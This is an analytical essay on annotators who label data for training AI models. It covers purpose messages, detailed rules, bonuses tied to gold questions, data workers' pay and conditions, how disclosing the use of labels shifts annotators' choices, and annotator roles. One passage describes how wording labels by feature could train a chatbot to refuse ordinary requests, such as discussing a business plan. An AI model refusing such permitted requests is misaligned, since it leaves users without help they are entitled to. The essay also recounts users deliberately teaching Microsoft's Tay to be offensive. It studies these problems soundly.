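Earlier research had found that higher pay made online workers more willing to accept a task, or quicker to finish it, but did not improve their work. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a sense of purpose could improve quality where pay did not. The researchers varied both in a Mechanical Turk task in which workers looked for malaria parasites in images of blood cells. Some workers believed they were helping a non-profit organisation and others a company. The non-profit framing improved accuracy, and pay did not cancel out this effect, though some psychologists had feared it would.

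This result is more encouraging than Chandler and Kapelner's, but it comes from a different comparison. Changing the employer from a company to a charity changes more than the purpose of the work, because people may trust a charity more or feel worse about cheating it. An AI developer also can't become a charity just to get better labels. Chandler and Kapelner changed only what workers knew about the task, which is closer to what an annotation manager can do.

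Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014) compared the effects of purpose, pay and praise in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*. A research centre at Zhejiang University in China hired 413 students to type survey answers into a database for two hours, at a flat fee of 50 yuan, then about $8. A research assistant told some of them that researchers needed the data before they could begin their analysis. She told the others that someone had already entered the data but another researcher insisted on having it done again, and she made clear that she saw no point in this. Within each group, some students received only the flat fee, some received an extra yuan for each completed questionnaire, and some competed for a smiley badge that the assistant gave to the hardest worker.

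Among students paid a flat fee, those who thought the work was pointless entered 1,598 answers on average, and those who thought researchers needed it entered 1,844, or 15 per cent more. Given the standard error, the true effect could be anywhere between 7 and 24 per cent. Among students who thought the work was pointless, the extra yuan raised output by 9 per cent and the badge by 18 per cent.

The extra pay was expensive for what it achieved. A questionnaire had 151 questions, so a student on the piece rate completed less than one more questionnaire than a student on the flat fee, but earned about 11.50 yuan more in total. Each additional questionnaire therefore cost nearly 13 yuan, compared with under 5 yuan for an ordinary one. Explaining that researchers needed the data did not increase wage costs.

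Extra pay helped whether or not students thought the work was useful, but the badge made no difference to those who already thought it was. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that purpose and praise both work by letting people think well of themselves, so adding one to the other achieves little. They drew the same conclusion in the published version, *The effects of financial and recognition incentives across work contexts* (2017). If this applies to annotators, a programme that already praises its best people in public may gain little from telling them about the model.

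The study doesn't show whether purpose attracts people to a job, since the students had already turned up when they heard about the purpose. It also isn't a good test of whether purpose improves accuracy. The researchers found no systematic difference in mistakes, but two thirds of the students got less than 1 per cent of their entries wrong, so there was hardly any room to improve.

The 15 per cent difference is also probably too high a forecast for annotation. It compares useful work with work that even the supervisor considered a waste of time, whereas most annotators are told nothing about the purpose of their work. In the cell-labelling experiment, people who knew the medical purpose labelled 34 per cent more images than those whose labels were discarded, but only 23 per cent more than those who were told no purpose. If the students responded similarly, part of the 15 per cent arose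 because pointless work discouraged the students assigned to it.

*Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) describes a randomised trial with volunteers who label data for scientists on the largest online platform for volunteer research. Some volunteers read about the result their work would contribute to, and others read about what the work would require of them. Both messages improved accuracy but reduced the amount of work volunteers did. One likely reason is that the information put off people who were poorly suited to the project. An annotation manager could get the same benefit by describing the work honestly in the job advert, which would do more good than a message to people she has already hired.

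Two of the four studies found that purpose improved accuracy, one found little or no gain, and one could not have detected a gain. The two positive results could be partly due to the employer's charitable status and to which workers stayed. A small improvement is plausible, but nobody has shown that a purpose message would noticeably reduce random clicking.

### Clear rules and a bonus for accuracy

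Purpose messages assume that annotators know how to do the task well and need a reason to try. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested the effect of better instructions. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked each to decide whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users.

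About a third of the annotators worked from a vague standard, which said only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Another third had detailed rules, which required entrances to be free of steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres, and required a handrail on any ramp. The rest had incomplete rules that left out the two-centimetre limit and the handrail requirement. Half of the annotators could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

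Annotators with the detailed rules got 85.6 per cent of the photographs right, compared with 74.9 per cent for those with the vague standard. Those with the incomplete rules got 76.8 per cent right, so the benefit came mainly from the specific details. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent overall, but its effect was statistically clear only among people who had the detailed rules, so trying harder seems to help most when people know what to look for.

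The bonus may have done so little because small improvements earned people little. For someone who gets 77 per cent of answers right, one more percentage point of accuracy raises the chance of getting at least eight out of ten by about three percentage points, which is worth 9 pence. The bonus was also expensive. At the average accuracy of the people offered it, about two thirds would earn it, so it cost roughly £2 per person for two more correct answers, or £1 each, compared with base pay of 4.5 pence per photograph. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' study also made no clear difference.

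Annotators also took longer when they had more reason to be careful. Those with a chance of a bonus spent 27 per cent more time on each photograph, and those with detailed rules spent 15 per cent more than those with the vague standard. If annotators are paid by the hour, the developer would have to pay for the extra time. If they are paid per label, they would earn less per hour.

More detailed rules also reduced a systematic error. People working from the vague standard recognised at least 86 per cent of the accessible entrances but only 60 per cent of the inaccessible ones, so a model trained on their labels would tend to overlook barriers. The detailed rules raised recognition of inaccessible entrances to 76 per cent. This improvement matters more than an equal reduction in errors from random clicking, because extra labels can't correct errors that run consistently in one direction.

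The size of the effect needs some caution, because Laux and colleagues used the detailed rules to decide which answers were correct. An annotator who judged a ramp without a handrail usable was marked wrong, even though a wheelchair user might have been able to use it. The experiment therefore shows that clear rules make annotators apply the developer's definition, but not necessarily that they judge accessibility better.

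Clear rules can give developers the preference labels they want. If the guidelines explain which compliments count as flattery, with examples, annotators don't have to guess. But if the definition is bad, thousands of annotators will repeat the same mistake. Clear rules also suppress honest differences in taste, which a developer may want to keep.

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Change | Compared with | Work done | Accuracy |
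|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose, cell labelling | No purpose given | 23% more images | +0.7 points, may be chance |
| Labels discarded, cell labelling | No purpose given | 8% fewer images, may be chance | −7.2 points |
| Useful work, data entry | Pointless work | 15% more answers | No clear difference |
| One yuan per questionnaire, data entry | Flat fee | 9% more answers | No clear difference |
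| Smiley badge, data entry | Flat fee | 18% more answers | No clear difference |
| Detailed rules, building entrances | Vague standard | Fixed at 100 photographs | +10.7 points |
| £3 accuracy bonus, building entrances | No bonus | Fixed at 100 photographs | +1.9 points |

Percentage-point gains from different tasks are hard to compare, because a point may be easy to gain in one task and difficult in another. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of accuracy among workers puts them on a similar scale. On that scale, the detailed rules raised accuracy by about 1.3 standard deviations and the bonus by 0.2. The medical purpose raised it by 0.1, even using the more favourable figure that counts each worker equally. The marking scheme favours the rules, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold difference. A manager with vague guidelines should rewrite them before writing an inspiring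 message.

### Bonuses tied to gold questions

Laux and colleagues could pay for accuracy because they had an answer for every photograph, but most preference pairs have no agreed answer. A developer also can't pay an annotator according to how well the finished model performs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this performance reflects many people's labels, is known only later and is noisy. A bonus has to depend on something the developer can measure for each annotator, such as answers to gold questions or consistency on repeated pairs.

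*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard economic model of an employer who can't observe effort. The company announces a base payment and a bonus for passing a test on gold questions. The annotator then decides how much care to take. In one version of the model, she judges a share θ of the pairs properly and clicks at random on the rest. She chooses the θ that best balances effort against expected pay.

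This makes the test different from an ordinary statistical one, because the annotator adjusts her behaviour to the pass mark. Suppose she gets 95 per cent of gold questions right when careful and 50 per cent when guessing, and she needs 80 out of 100 for the bonus. If she guesses on a fifth of the pairs, she saves a fifth of the effort, and although her expected score falls to 86, she still passes about 96 per cent of the time. A higher pass mark would make guessing riskier, but it would also deny the bonus to some careful but unlucky annotators.

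If the bonus instead grows with every correct answer, guessing on a fifth of the pairs always costs her 9 per cent of the maximum. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares the two kinds of bonus mathematically, using the gap between what the company achieves and what it could achieve if it saw the annotator's effort directly. With n checked labels, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark, and to 1/n when pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 25 to 100 checked labels divides the gap by about 2.4 under a pass mark and by 4 under the bonus that rises with the score. These rates apply to large numbers of labels, so they don't show which bonus is better when an annotator answers only ten gold questions.

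The theory also implies that gold questions need answers that careful people agree on, because otherwise the bonus punishes honest disagreement. The questions must also look like ordinary work, because an annotator who can spot them will be careful only on those. Liu, Cai and their co-authors used a reward model to pick suitable pairs from human preference data and tested them on Prolific. The pairs were a better measure of how carefully people worked than the common survey check of instructing people to choose a particular option. The result supports using gold questions to measure effort, but it doesn't establish how much a bonus based on them would improve the other labels.

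The version of the model in which people either judge a pair properly or click at random also leaves out shortcuts, such as always picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is right in most gold questions, the company will be paying people to take that shortcut, so balancing the questions by length matters even more when pay depends on them.

### Reaching annotators through advertising

Bonuses, rules and official messages all depend on the employer, but one proposal would reach annotators directly. Advertisers can use browsing data to find people who visit annotation platforms, so a campaign could show them adverts on those platforms and on the forums they use. The adverts would link to short guides explaining how annotators' individual choices affect AI systems, and companies that train annotators could help distribute the guides.

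In the proposal's example, an annotator called Maria compares two answers to a user who says he is writing science fiction and asks how a virus could spread through an air-conditioning system. One answer is cautious and general, while the other explains airflow in detail and cites real cases. Neither is plainly wrong, and Maria's choice helps teach the model how much detail to give when information could be misused. The author hopes that an annotator who has read a guide would notice what is at stake.

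The author also concedes that changes in annotators' behaviour would be difficult or impossible to verify. An outside group would know how many people clicked on an advert, but it would never see their labels. Companies might resist attempts to influence their workforce, and annotators might see the campaign as ideological interference. The author suggests addressing this with positive, professional language about sharing responsibility for safe AI.

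Friendly wording wouldn't resolve a conflict between the campaign and the employer's instructions. If Maria's employer tells her to reward detailed answers and the campaign encourages caution, she could lose her job for following the campaign. If many annotators followed it, their labels would be skewed in the same direction, and the developer wouldn't know why. The campaign would then be changing which answers annotators choose rather than how hard they try, and an employer would have good reason to treat that as tampering.

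The experiments on a sense of purpose offer little support for the idea either. Chandler and Kapelner's workers heard about the tumour cells immediately before labelling them, in a video they couldn't skip, and saw reminders on the screen as they worked, but the effect on accuracy was too small to detect. An advert about AI in general, seen on another day, would probably do less. A guide might still be useful to annotators who want to understand their work, and that is a better reason to write one than any expected improvement in the labels.

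### When purpose takes the place of pay

A message about purpose costs an employer far less than higher wages, more time or better training, so employers may use it as a substitute for them. Chandler and Kapelner wanted to know whether it could get employers more and better work for lower pay. Workers who knew the medical purpose of their task earned $1.34 an hour, and those who were told no purpose earned $1.41. The difference could be chance, and the falling piece rate reduces the hourly pay of anyone who continues for longer. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that managers may do better to talk to workers about the value of their work than to set up complicated pay schemes.

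Messages that give annotators a sense of purpose might be substituting for better pay and benefits. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) describes the conditions of data workers in the United States, based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 in-depth interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

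Much of their time was also unpaid. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns less than $12 an hour.

The survey comes from the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and an advocacy group that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers. Both want better conditions for these workers, and a union is likely to hear most from people with complaints. The survey had only 160 respondents, so its percentages are at best a rough guide to the whole workforce. Pay also varies widely. *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) reports that specialists such as lawyers and investment bankers can earn $150 an hour or more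 for training AI, although their work is precarious too.

Companies dispute who is responsible for these conditions and how much the work matters. When the Guardian reported similar complaints from people who rate Google's AI products, Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It added that their ratings are one of many data points combined to measure how well its systems work, and don't directly affect its models. If that is accurate, a supplier that tells those raters they are shaping the model would be misleading them. The industry can't easily emphasise annotators' influence to get more effort while playing it down when they ask for better pay.

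Telling annotators the purpose of their work does not give them more time or training, and the survey's findings on those two problems are the most relevant to accuracy. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

Telling annotators what their labels are for can also lower their effort. In the survey, 36 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. An annotator who hears that her labels will make a model better at her kind of work may reasonably put less effort into them. Leaving out that information would make the message more motivating but less honest, and annotators who found out would have reason to distrust what the company told them afterward.

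Appealing to annotators' sense of responsibility is a particular problem when they have little control over the outcome. A manager may tell them that a careless label could harm a vulnerable user, even though the developer writes the guidelines, sets the time limit and decides which model to release. An annotator who takes the warning seriously may blame herself for harm she couldn't have prevented. The warning is fairer, and more likely to improve the labels, if she has enough time to read both answers she is comparing, can decline comparisons she isn't qualified to judge, and gets a reply when she reports that a guideline makes no sense.

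## How telling annotators the use changes what they choose

An annotator who learns what her labels are for may choose differently even if she works no harder. With the two answers about the business plan, someone who thinks she is filling in a survey might pick the one with the compliments because she enjoyed reading it. If she knows her choice will train a chatbot for millions of people, she might pick the one that points out the weakness, because she thinks chatbots should be frank. She reads both answers equally carefully in each case, so a check for careless labelling would not detect the difference.

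A developer who tells annotators how their labels will be used therefore needs to know which of these two choices to collect. No published experiment has tested how telling annotators affects preference labels, but several have tested how people's choices change when they know an AI will learn from them.

### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

The clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the total.

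Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people through Prolific to play as responders. Each person saw 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half of them labelled as coming from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session, and told the rest nothing about training. In every round, the first group also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was training an AI.

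People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than other participants did, but accepted higher offers about as often. They may have rejected low offers only to get better ones for themselves in the follow-up, since rejections could teach the AI that low offers fail. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 335 people and added a group whose AI would face only other people. That group rejected about as many unfair offers as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who knew of no training, and also more offers of $4, which researchers usually count as fair.

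Judging by the paper's test statistics, believing they were training an AI made people less willing to accept unfair offers, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. In the cell-labelling experiment, knowing the medical purpose raised accuracy by only 0.1. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that knowing how their labels will be used may affect what people choose more than how carefully they work.

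Participants gave up very little money. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might give up less to train an AI if more money were at stake. But for annotation, low stakes make the experiment more realistic, because an annotator usually earns the same whichever answer she picks.

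Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same change in behaviour across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited people back and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time, those who had trained one before kept to their new behaviour. The researchers see this as a habit, although some people may just have wanted to be consistent, or may have changed their minds about what was fair. Whatever the reason, a manager who tells annotators how their labels will be used on one project may find that this still affects their choices on the next.

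People's reasons for rejecting the offers are less clear. The researchers didn't ask them, and Wouter Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The webcam picture may have made people feel watched, which could explain part of the difference. Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from their responses, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

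*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three experiments in which fairness conflicted with self-interest. This time the AI learned to respond to offers, and either the participants or other people would make offers to it later. If $10 were at stake, an AI that had learned to accept $1 would let the proposer keep $9. A participant who expected to make those offers therefore gained twice by accepting unfair ones, because she earned money immediately and trained an AI she could exploit later.

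People still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign of intuition more than deliberation. But someone who deliberated and concluded that an AI should refuse insulting offers would also reject them. The rejections are good evidence that people weren't trying to maximise their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating.

An annotator who knows she is training a model may likewise choose what she thinks an AI should do, even if she would have chosen something else for herself.

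### Learning that an algorithm will affect strangers

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021) tested whether people choose less selfishly when their choices affect a later group. It used the same game as these economists' study of diluted influence, in which a decider splits money with a receiver and her choices train an algorithm to do the same. The 161 deciders were in five groups, and the baseline group appears to be the same 34 people who trained an algorithm alone in the dilution study, so the two studies are not independent.

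In three of the groups, the algorithm would also decide for a future pair of participants, giving equal weight to the original decider's choices and the new decider's.

| What the deciders knew | Deciders | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm decides for their own pair only | 34 | 70.29% | 66.01% |
| It also decides for a future pair | 34 | 71.08% | 68.30% |
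| It also decides for a future pair, and they earn half of what it gives the future decider | 30 | 73.00% | 73.00% |
| As in the row above, but with a 50% chance of earning half of the future receiver's share instead | 31 | 58.71% | 48.39% |
| It decides for their own pair only, with a 50% chance that the two people's shares are swapped | 32 | 63.85% | 58.16% |

Telling deciders about the future pair made almost no difference. Selfish choices rose by 0.8 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 9-point rise. A share in the future decider's earnings had no clear effect either. Selfish choices fell sharply only when deciders might get the future receiver's share.

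Money alone doesn't explain that fall. Even with the possible swap, 90 per cent of a decider's expected earnings came from the decider's share, whether she or the algorithm chose it, so the selfish option still paid best. People in the last row had a stronger financial reason to look after the receiver, because only 75 per cent of their earnings came from the decider's share, yet they chose more selfishly than those who might get the future receiver's share. The evidence for that difference is weak across all games (p = 0.08) and somewhat stronger in games where the two people's interests conflicted (p = 0.04). Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people take responsibility for a future group when they could also be hurt by the algorithm's choices.

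These deciders seem much less concerned about strangers than the people who gave up money to train a fair AI. But all of them knew before their first choice that they were training an algorithm, so the study tested only the effect of learning who else the algorithm would affect. The second ultimatum experiment similarly compared people who trained an AI for themselves with people who trained one for others, and it also found no difference. So people change their choices when they learn that an AI is learning from them, but whom the AI will affect seems to matter much less.

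Fairness also means something different in the two games. A responder who rejects a low offer is demanding a fair share for herself and punishing the proposer, which may be satisfying in itself, while a decider who chooses the fair split gives money to someone else and gets nothing in return. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to games like the decider's.

Most people who compare chatbot answers already know that they are training an AI, as the 161 deciders did, so telling them more about the users may not change their choices much. Disclosing the purpose is more likely to affect people who don't know that their work trains a model at all, such as someone transcribing short audio clips for an unnamed client. An annotator who expects to use the finished chatbot may also think harder about its users, as the deciders did when they might get the receiver's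 share, but nobody has tested this on preference labels.

### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

Annotators can also infer the use of their labels from the question itself. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each set was based on three features, such as high sugar content for meals. For each set, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people on Mechanical Turk label each item in each of two ways.

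In one version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if someone found any of them. In the other version, people read the rule, said whether the image or text broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

The two versions should have given the same result, because the rules depended only on the features. But people who judged whether a rule was broken found fewer violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was especially common in contentious cases, where at least a fifth of the people who labelled features disagreed with the rest. For 63 per cent of the contentious meals, the two versions gave significantly different results.

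Some of this gap could arise from asking three questions instead of one. If people wrongly see each feature 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly report at least one of the three 14 per cent of the time. People who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests they saw the features differently. But they ticked the features after giving their verdict, and someone who has just approved a meal will hesitate to add that it contains too much sugar.

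*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) offers the explanation that annotators consider the consequences, such as penalising someone for their clothes. The paper also cites the experiment as evidence that information about how labels will be used affects people's judgements. That goes slightly too far, because the researchers varied the rule and the question, not whether annotators were told that a model would enforce the rules.

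Another version of the experiment still asked people only about features but gave them some background, such as that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. Their answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule, and for meals and dogs the background made no clear difference. Describing the setting is therefore a poor substitute for asking annotators the question the model will be used to answer.

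Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of labels. In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels found more violations than human judges. If 11 out of 20 people call a dog large, but only 8 out of 20 say it breaks a ban on large dogs, a model that follows the majority will turn the dog away if it was trained on the first set of labels and let it in if it was trained on the second. Using feature labels reduced performance as much as, or more than, other problems developers worry about, such as noisy labels or too little data.

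A chatbot trained this way could refuse too many requests. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, DeepMind researchers asked annotators in 2022 whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". If the researchers had asked only whether an answer contained financial advice, annotators might have said yes to both answers about the business plan. A model trained to avoid every answer with that label could refuse to discuss the plan. If asked whether an answer broke the rule, the same annotators might allow a general remark about a weakness in the plan.

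A developer who wants a model to apply rules as people do should ask annotators for verdicts. For very dangerous requests, a developer may prefer the stricter feature labels, because a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong answer. But the developer should choose them deliberately, not end up with them because of how someone happened to word the question.

### What annotators want to know, and what they may refuse

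Many annotators say they would like to know what a task is for. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept about 150 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. The workers often found sentiment analysis and subjective ratings confusing. For such questions, 69 per cent wanted to know the purpose, 50 per cent wanted more context, and 35 per cent wanted to know which platform would use the labels.

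The survey shows only that workers think this information would help, not that it would improve the labels. They are probably right about questions that have no sensible answer without it. A 500-word reply may suit a research tool but not a voice assistant in a car. If annotators don't know which product they are training, some will imagine the research tool and others the voice assistant. Their labels will conflict even if they all agree about what makes a good reply for each product. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest that unspoken assumptions about a task may be an overlooked source of disagreement.

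Secrecy can also make people less honest. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 17 per cent of workers said they would answer a question untruthfully if they worried that someone would use the answer against them, and 80 per cent said they would do so if the question seemed to invade their privacy. The survey concerned personal details, such as age or gender, which people have more reason to hide than their opinion of a chatbot's answer. Still, it shows that workers who distrust a client may give false answers rather than quit.

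The strongest reason for telling annotators is that they can't object to a use they don't know about. The Somali speakers who transcribed audio for Appen had no chance to decide whether to work for a military client. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a student project on a related problem, the lack of warning about disturbing material. Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation, told the students about someone who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent.

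The students recommended telling annotators about the nature of an assignment at the start and letting them move to a less harmful one. The option to move matters because some annotators depend on this income and may feel unable to turn down the best-paid project. If they are told about a use they find wrong but aren't offered other work, they feel guilty and have little real choice.

If people leave, the remaining labels may no longer represent the original workforce. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators object to a military use and withdraw. They would have chosen the more cautious of two answers 80 per cent of the time, while the others choose it 50 per cent of the time. The cautious answer's share then falls from 59 to 50 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer can measure this shift by comparing earlier labels from people who left with labels from people who stayed.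 Keeping the use secret would avoid the shift, but some annotators would then be doing work they would have refused had they known its purpose.

### Labels meant to teach a lesson

People who design annotation tasks disagree about how much to disclose. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of them, 16 from industry and seven from universities, about warning workers of disturbing content. Some thought warnings built trust and led to better data. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Others feared that too much detail would influence the answers or discourage people from taking the task. A common compromise was vague wording, such as saying a task would collect opinions about a computer system.

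The interviews record what designers believe about warnings. They don't measure the effects of warnings or cover telling annotators a project's purpose. But the worry about influencing answers applies to purpose as well. An annotator who hears that a project aims to reduce flattery will look for flattery, and may start to see it in ordinary politeness.

Some people will misuse what they learn. Treiman and colleagues recount that Twitter users in 2016 deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and Microsoft had to take the account down within 16 hours. Annotators have less freedom than anonymous Twitter users because an employer can check their work and dismiss them. But a workforce of ten thousand will probably include some people who want a model to favour their political views, and they can influence the model more easily if they know what it is for.

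Even an annotator with good intentions may give a misleading label to get the result she wants. Suppose five annotators rate how harmful an answer is from 0 to 100, and the developer trains on the average. Four of them give it 40, while the fifth thinks it deserves 50. If she answers 50, the average is 42. If she expects the others to give 40, she can raise the average to 50 by answering 90, but the developer then has a false record of what she thinks.

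Choosing between two answers leaves less room for exaggeration, because an annotator can pick her preferred answer only once. She can still choose an answer she considers worse to teach the model a general lesson. For example, if one answer about a business plan is accurate but opens with a compliment, while the other is blunt and contains an error, an annotator who wants chatbots to flatter less might choose the blunt one. The reward model may then give higher scores to whatever else distinguishes that answer, including the error.

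No study has measured how often annotators do this. But it is plausible, because people in the ultimatum experiments also turned down offers they would otherwise have accepted when they believed an AI was learning from their choices. A developer could reduce the temptation by asking about accuracy and flattery separately, so that annotators could mark down the compliment without rejecting the accurate answer.

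Naming the client may also lead annotators to guess what the client wants. Someone who learns that her labels are for a companionship app may reward warmth even if the instructions don't mention it. A developer can often avoid this by describing the kind of product and its users without naming the company, which also protects most commercial secrets. But that isn't enough if an annotator might object to the client. For example, a translator may be happy to work on a speech interpreter for travellers but not on the same product for an army.

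### When a changed label is an error

Suppose an annotator switches from the flattering answer to the critical one after learning what her label is for. Whether the new label is better depends on whose judgement the developer needs. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles annotators can play.

Annotators in the role of extension apply the developer's views to more cases than the developer has time to judge. If they get one wrong, the developer can overrule them. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They treated less than 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a reason to turn an annotator away.

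When annotators serve as evidence, they know something the developer needs to find out. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's views, such as which words its members find offensive. The developer has reason to take their labels seriously even when they are surprising.

Annotators in the role of authority decide on the public's behalf how the model should behave. Their labels matter because of whom they represent, even if there is no correct answer to discover. Coyne argues that a single annotator has no such authority, but that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be guided by them.

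The table applies these roles to labels that change after annotators learn how the labels will be used. The examples are Coyne's, and the last column states what each role implies.

| Role | Example | When the changed label is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | When the developer would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | When the new answer is false, whatever the annotator's reason for changing it |
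| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | When the annotator reports what she wants the model to do instead of what people find offensive |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | When the annotator has misunderstood the use or is exaggerating to outweigh others |

Suppose the guidelines for the business-plan label tell annotators to mark down flattery, as Project Lily's do. The annotator is then applying the developer's judgement, so switching to the critical answer is an improvement. If the developer instead wants to know which answers people enjoy, the same switch is an error, because it hides that the annotator liked the compliments. If the developer has asked a representative group to decide how frank chatbots should be, the informed choice is the right one to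 record. Hiding the use would defeat the purpose, since the group can't decide how a product should behave without knowing what the product is.

Telling annotators the use can clarify a factual question, even though it doesn't change the facts. "Is this dose correct?" may have one answer for adults and another for children. An annotator who assumed the dose was for an adult may have good reason to change her label when she learns that the chatbot is for parents, because the developer meant to ask about children.

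The same reasoning applies to people who find fewer violations when they judge whether a rule was broken. If the rule is the developer's own, the developer can judge a sample of cases to see whether the leniency is right. But if the rule is supposed to reflect what a community tolerates, the leniency may be what the developer needs to know.

Telling annotators how their labels will be used can move them from one role to another. Coyne points out that asking which answer best fits company policy reminds annotators that their authority is limited. Asking whether a system should be able to produce an answer invites them to decide for themselves. A manager who tells annotators that their choices will shape a chatbot used by millions also invites them to decide, even if their guidelines are to follow company policy. Some annotators will then follow the guidelines and others their consciences,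 and the developer will pool their answers as if they had all answered the same question.

Annotators also deserve to be told honestly which role they have. Most annotation programmes don't recruit a representative sample of the public, and many remove people who disagree with the developer. Coyne warns that a developer can keep control while claiming to rely on annotators' independent judgement, which makes them appear partly responsible for harmful answers. Telling annotators that they decide how AI behaves, then overruling them whenever they disagree, would shift responsibility in the same way. If the developer intends to make the decisions, it is fairer to tell annotators that their job is to apply its guidelines.

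A single answer may raise questions that call for different annotator roles, such as whether it is accurate, whether it is offensive and whether its tone suits the product. Coyne recommends handling these questions separately, with different annotators, instructions and checks where necessary. This costs more than asking which answer is better overall, but it makes disclosure easier to manage. The developer can describe the product and its users before anyone accepts the job, so that people who object can refuse, and then ask precise questions in each task. An annotator asked whether most people would find a sentence offensive has less room to answer according to what she wants the chatbot to become. Disclosure will probably still have some influence. People in the ultimatum game only had to accept or reject an offer, and they still changed their answers when they believed an AI was learning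 from them.

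## How to show annotators what their labels taught the model

An annotator who knows that her labels train a chatbot still doesn't know what they taught it. Choosing the frank answer about the business plan may have made the model more willing to point out weaknesses. But if frank answers also tend to be shorter, it may have taught the model to be brief instead.

An annotation programme can give annotators several kinds of feedback. A reviewer's correction contains nothing about the model. A progress graph or a batch of new answers shows how the model behaves, but not which labels made it behave that way. Influence functions estimate how a single label changed the reward model, and verbal summaries describe what a whole set of labels rewards. The last two come closest to connecting labels with behaviour, but researchers haven't yet tested whether they help working annotators.

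| What the annotator sees | How soon | Main cost | Tried with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's correction | Hours or days | The reviewer's time | Yes, on a writing task |
| A graph of the model's progress | Seconds in a game, weeks for a chatbot | Finding a measure worth showing | Yes, with volunteers training a program to play Tetris |
| Answers from the latest model | About a week | Frequent retraining | Yes, in ordinary practice, but the effect on annotators is unclear |
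| An estimate of what her labels changed | After the reward model has trained | Computing time and expert-judged test pairs | Only with a simulated annotator |
| A description of what the labels reward | Once the labels are in | AI processing and human checking | No, only with developers in mind |

### Corrections from a reviewer

If a reviewer costs $1 a label, checking 5 per cent of a 10,000-label job adds $500 to a bill of $5,000. Annotators then learn within days which labels the reviewer would have chosen differently.

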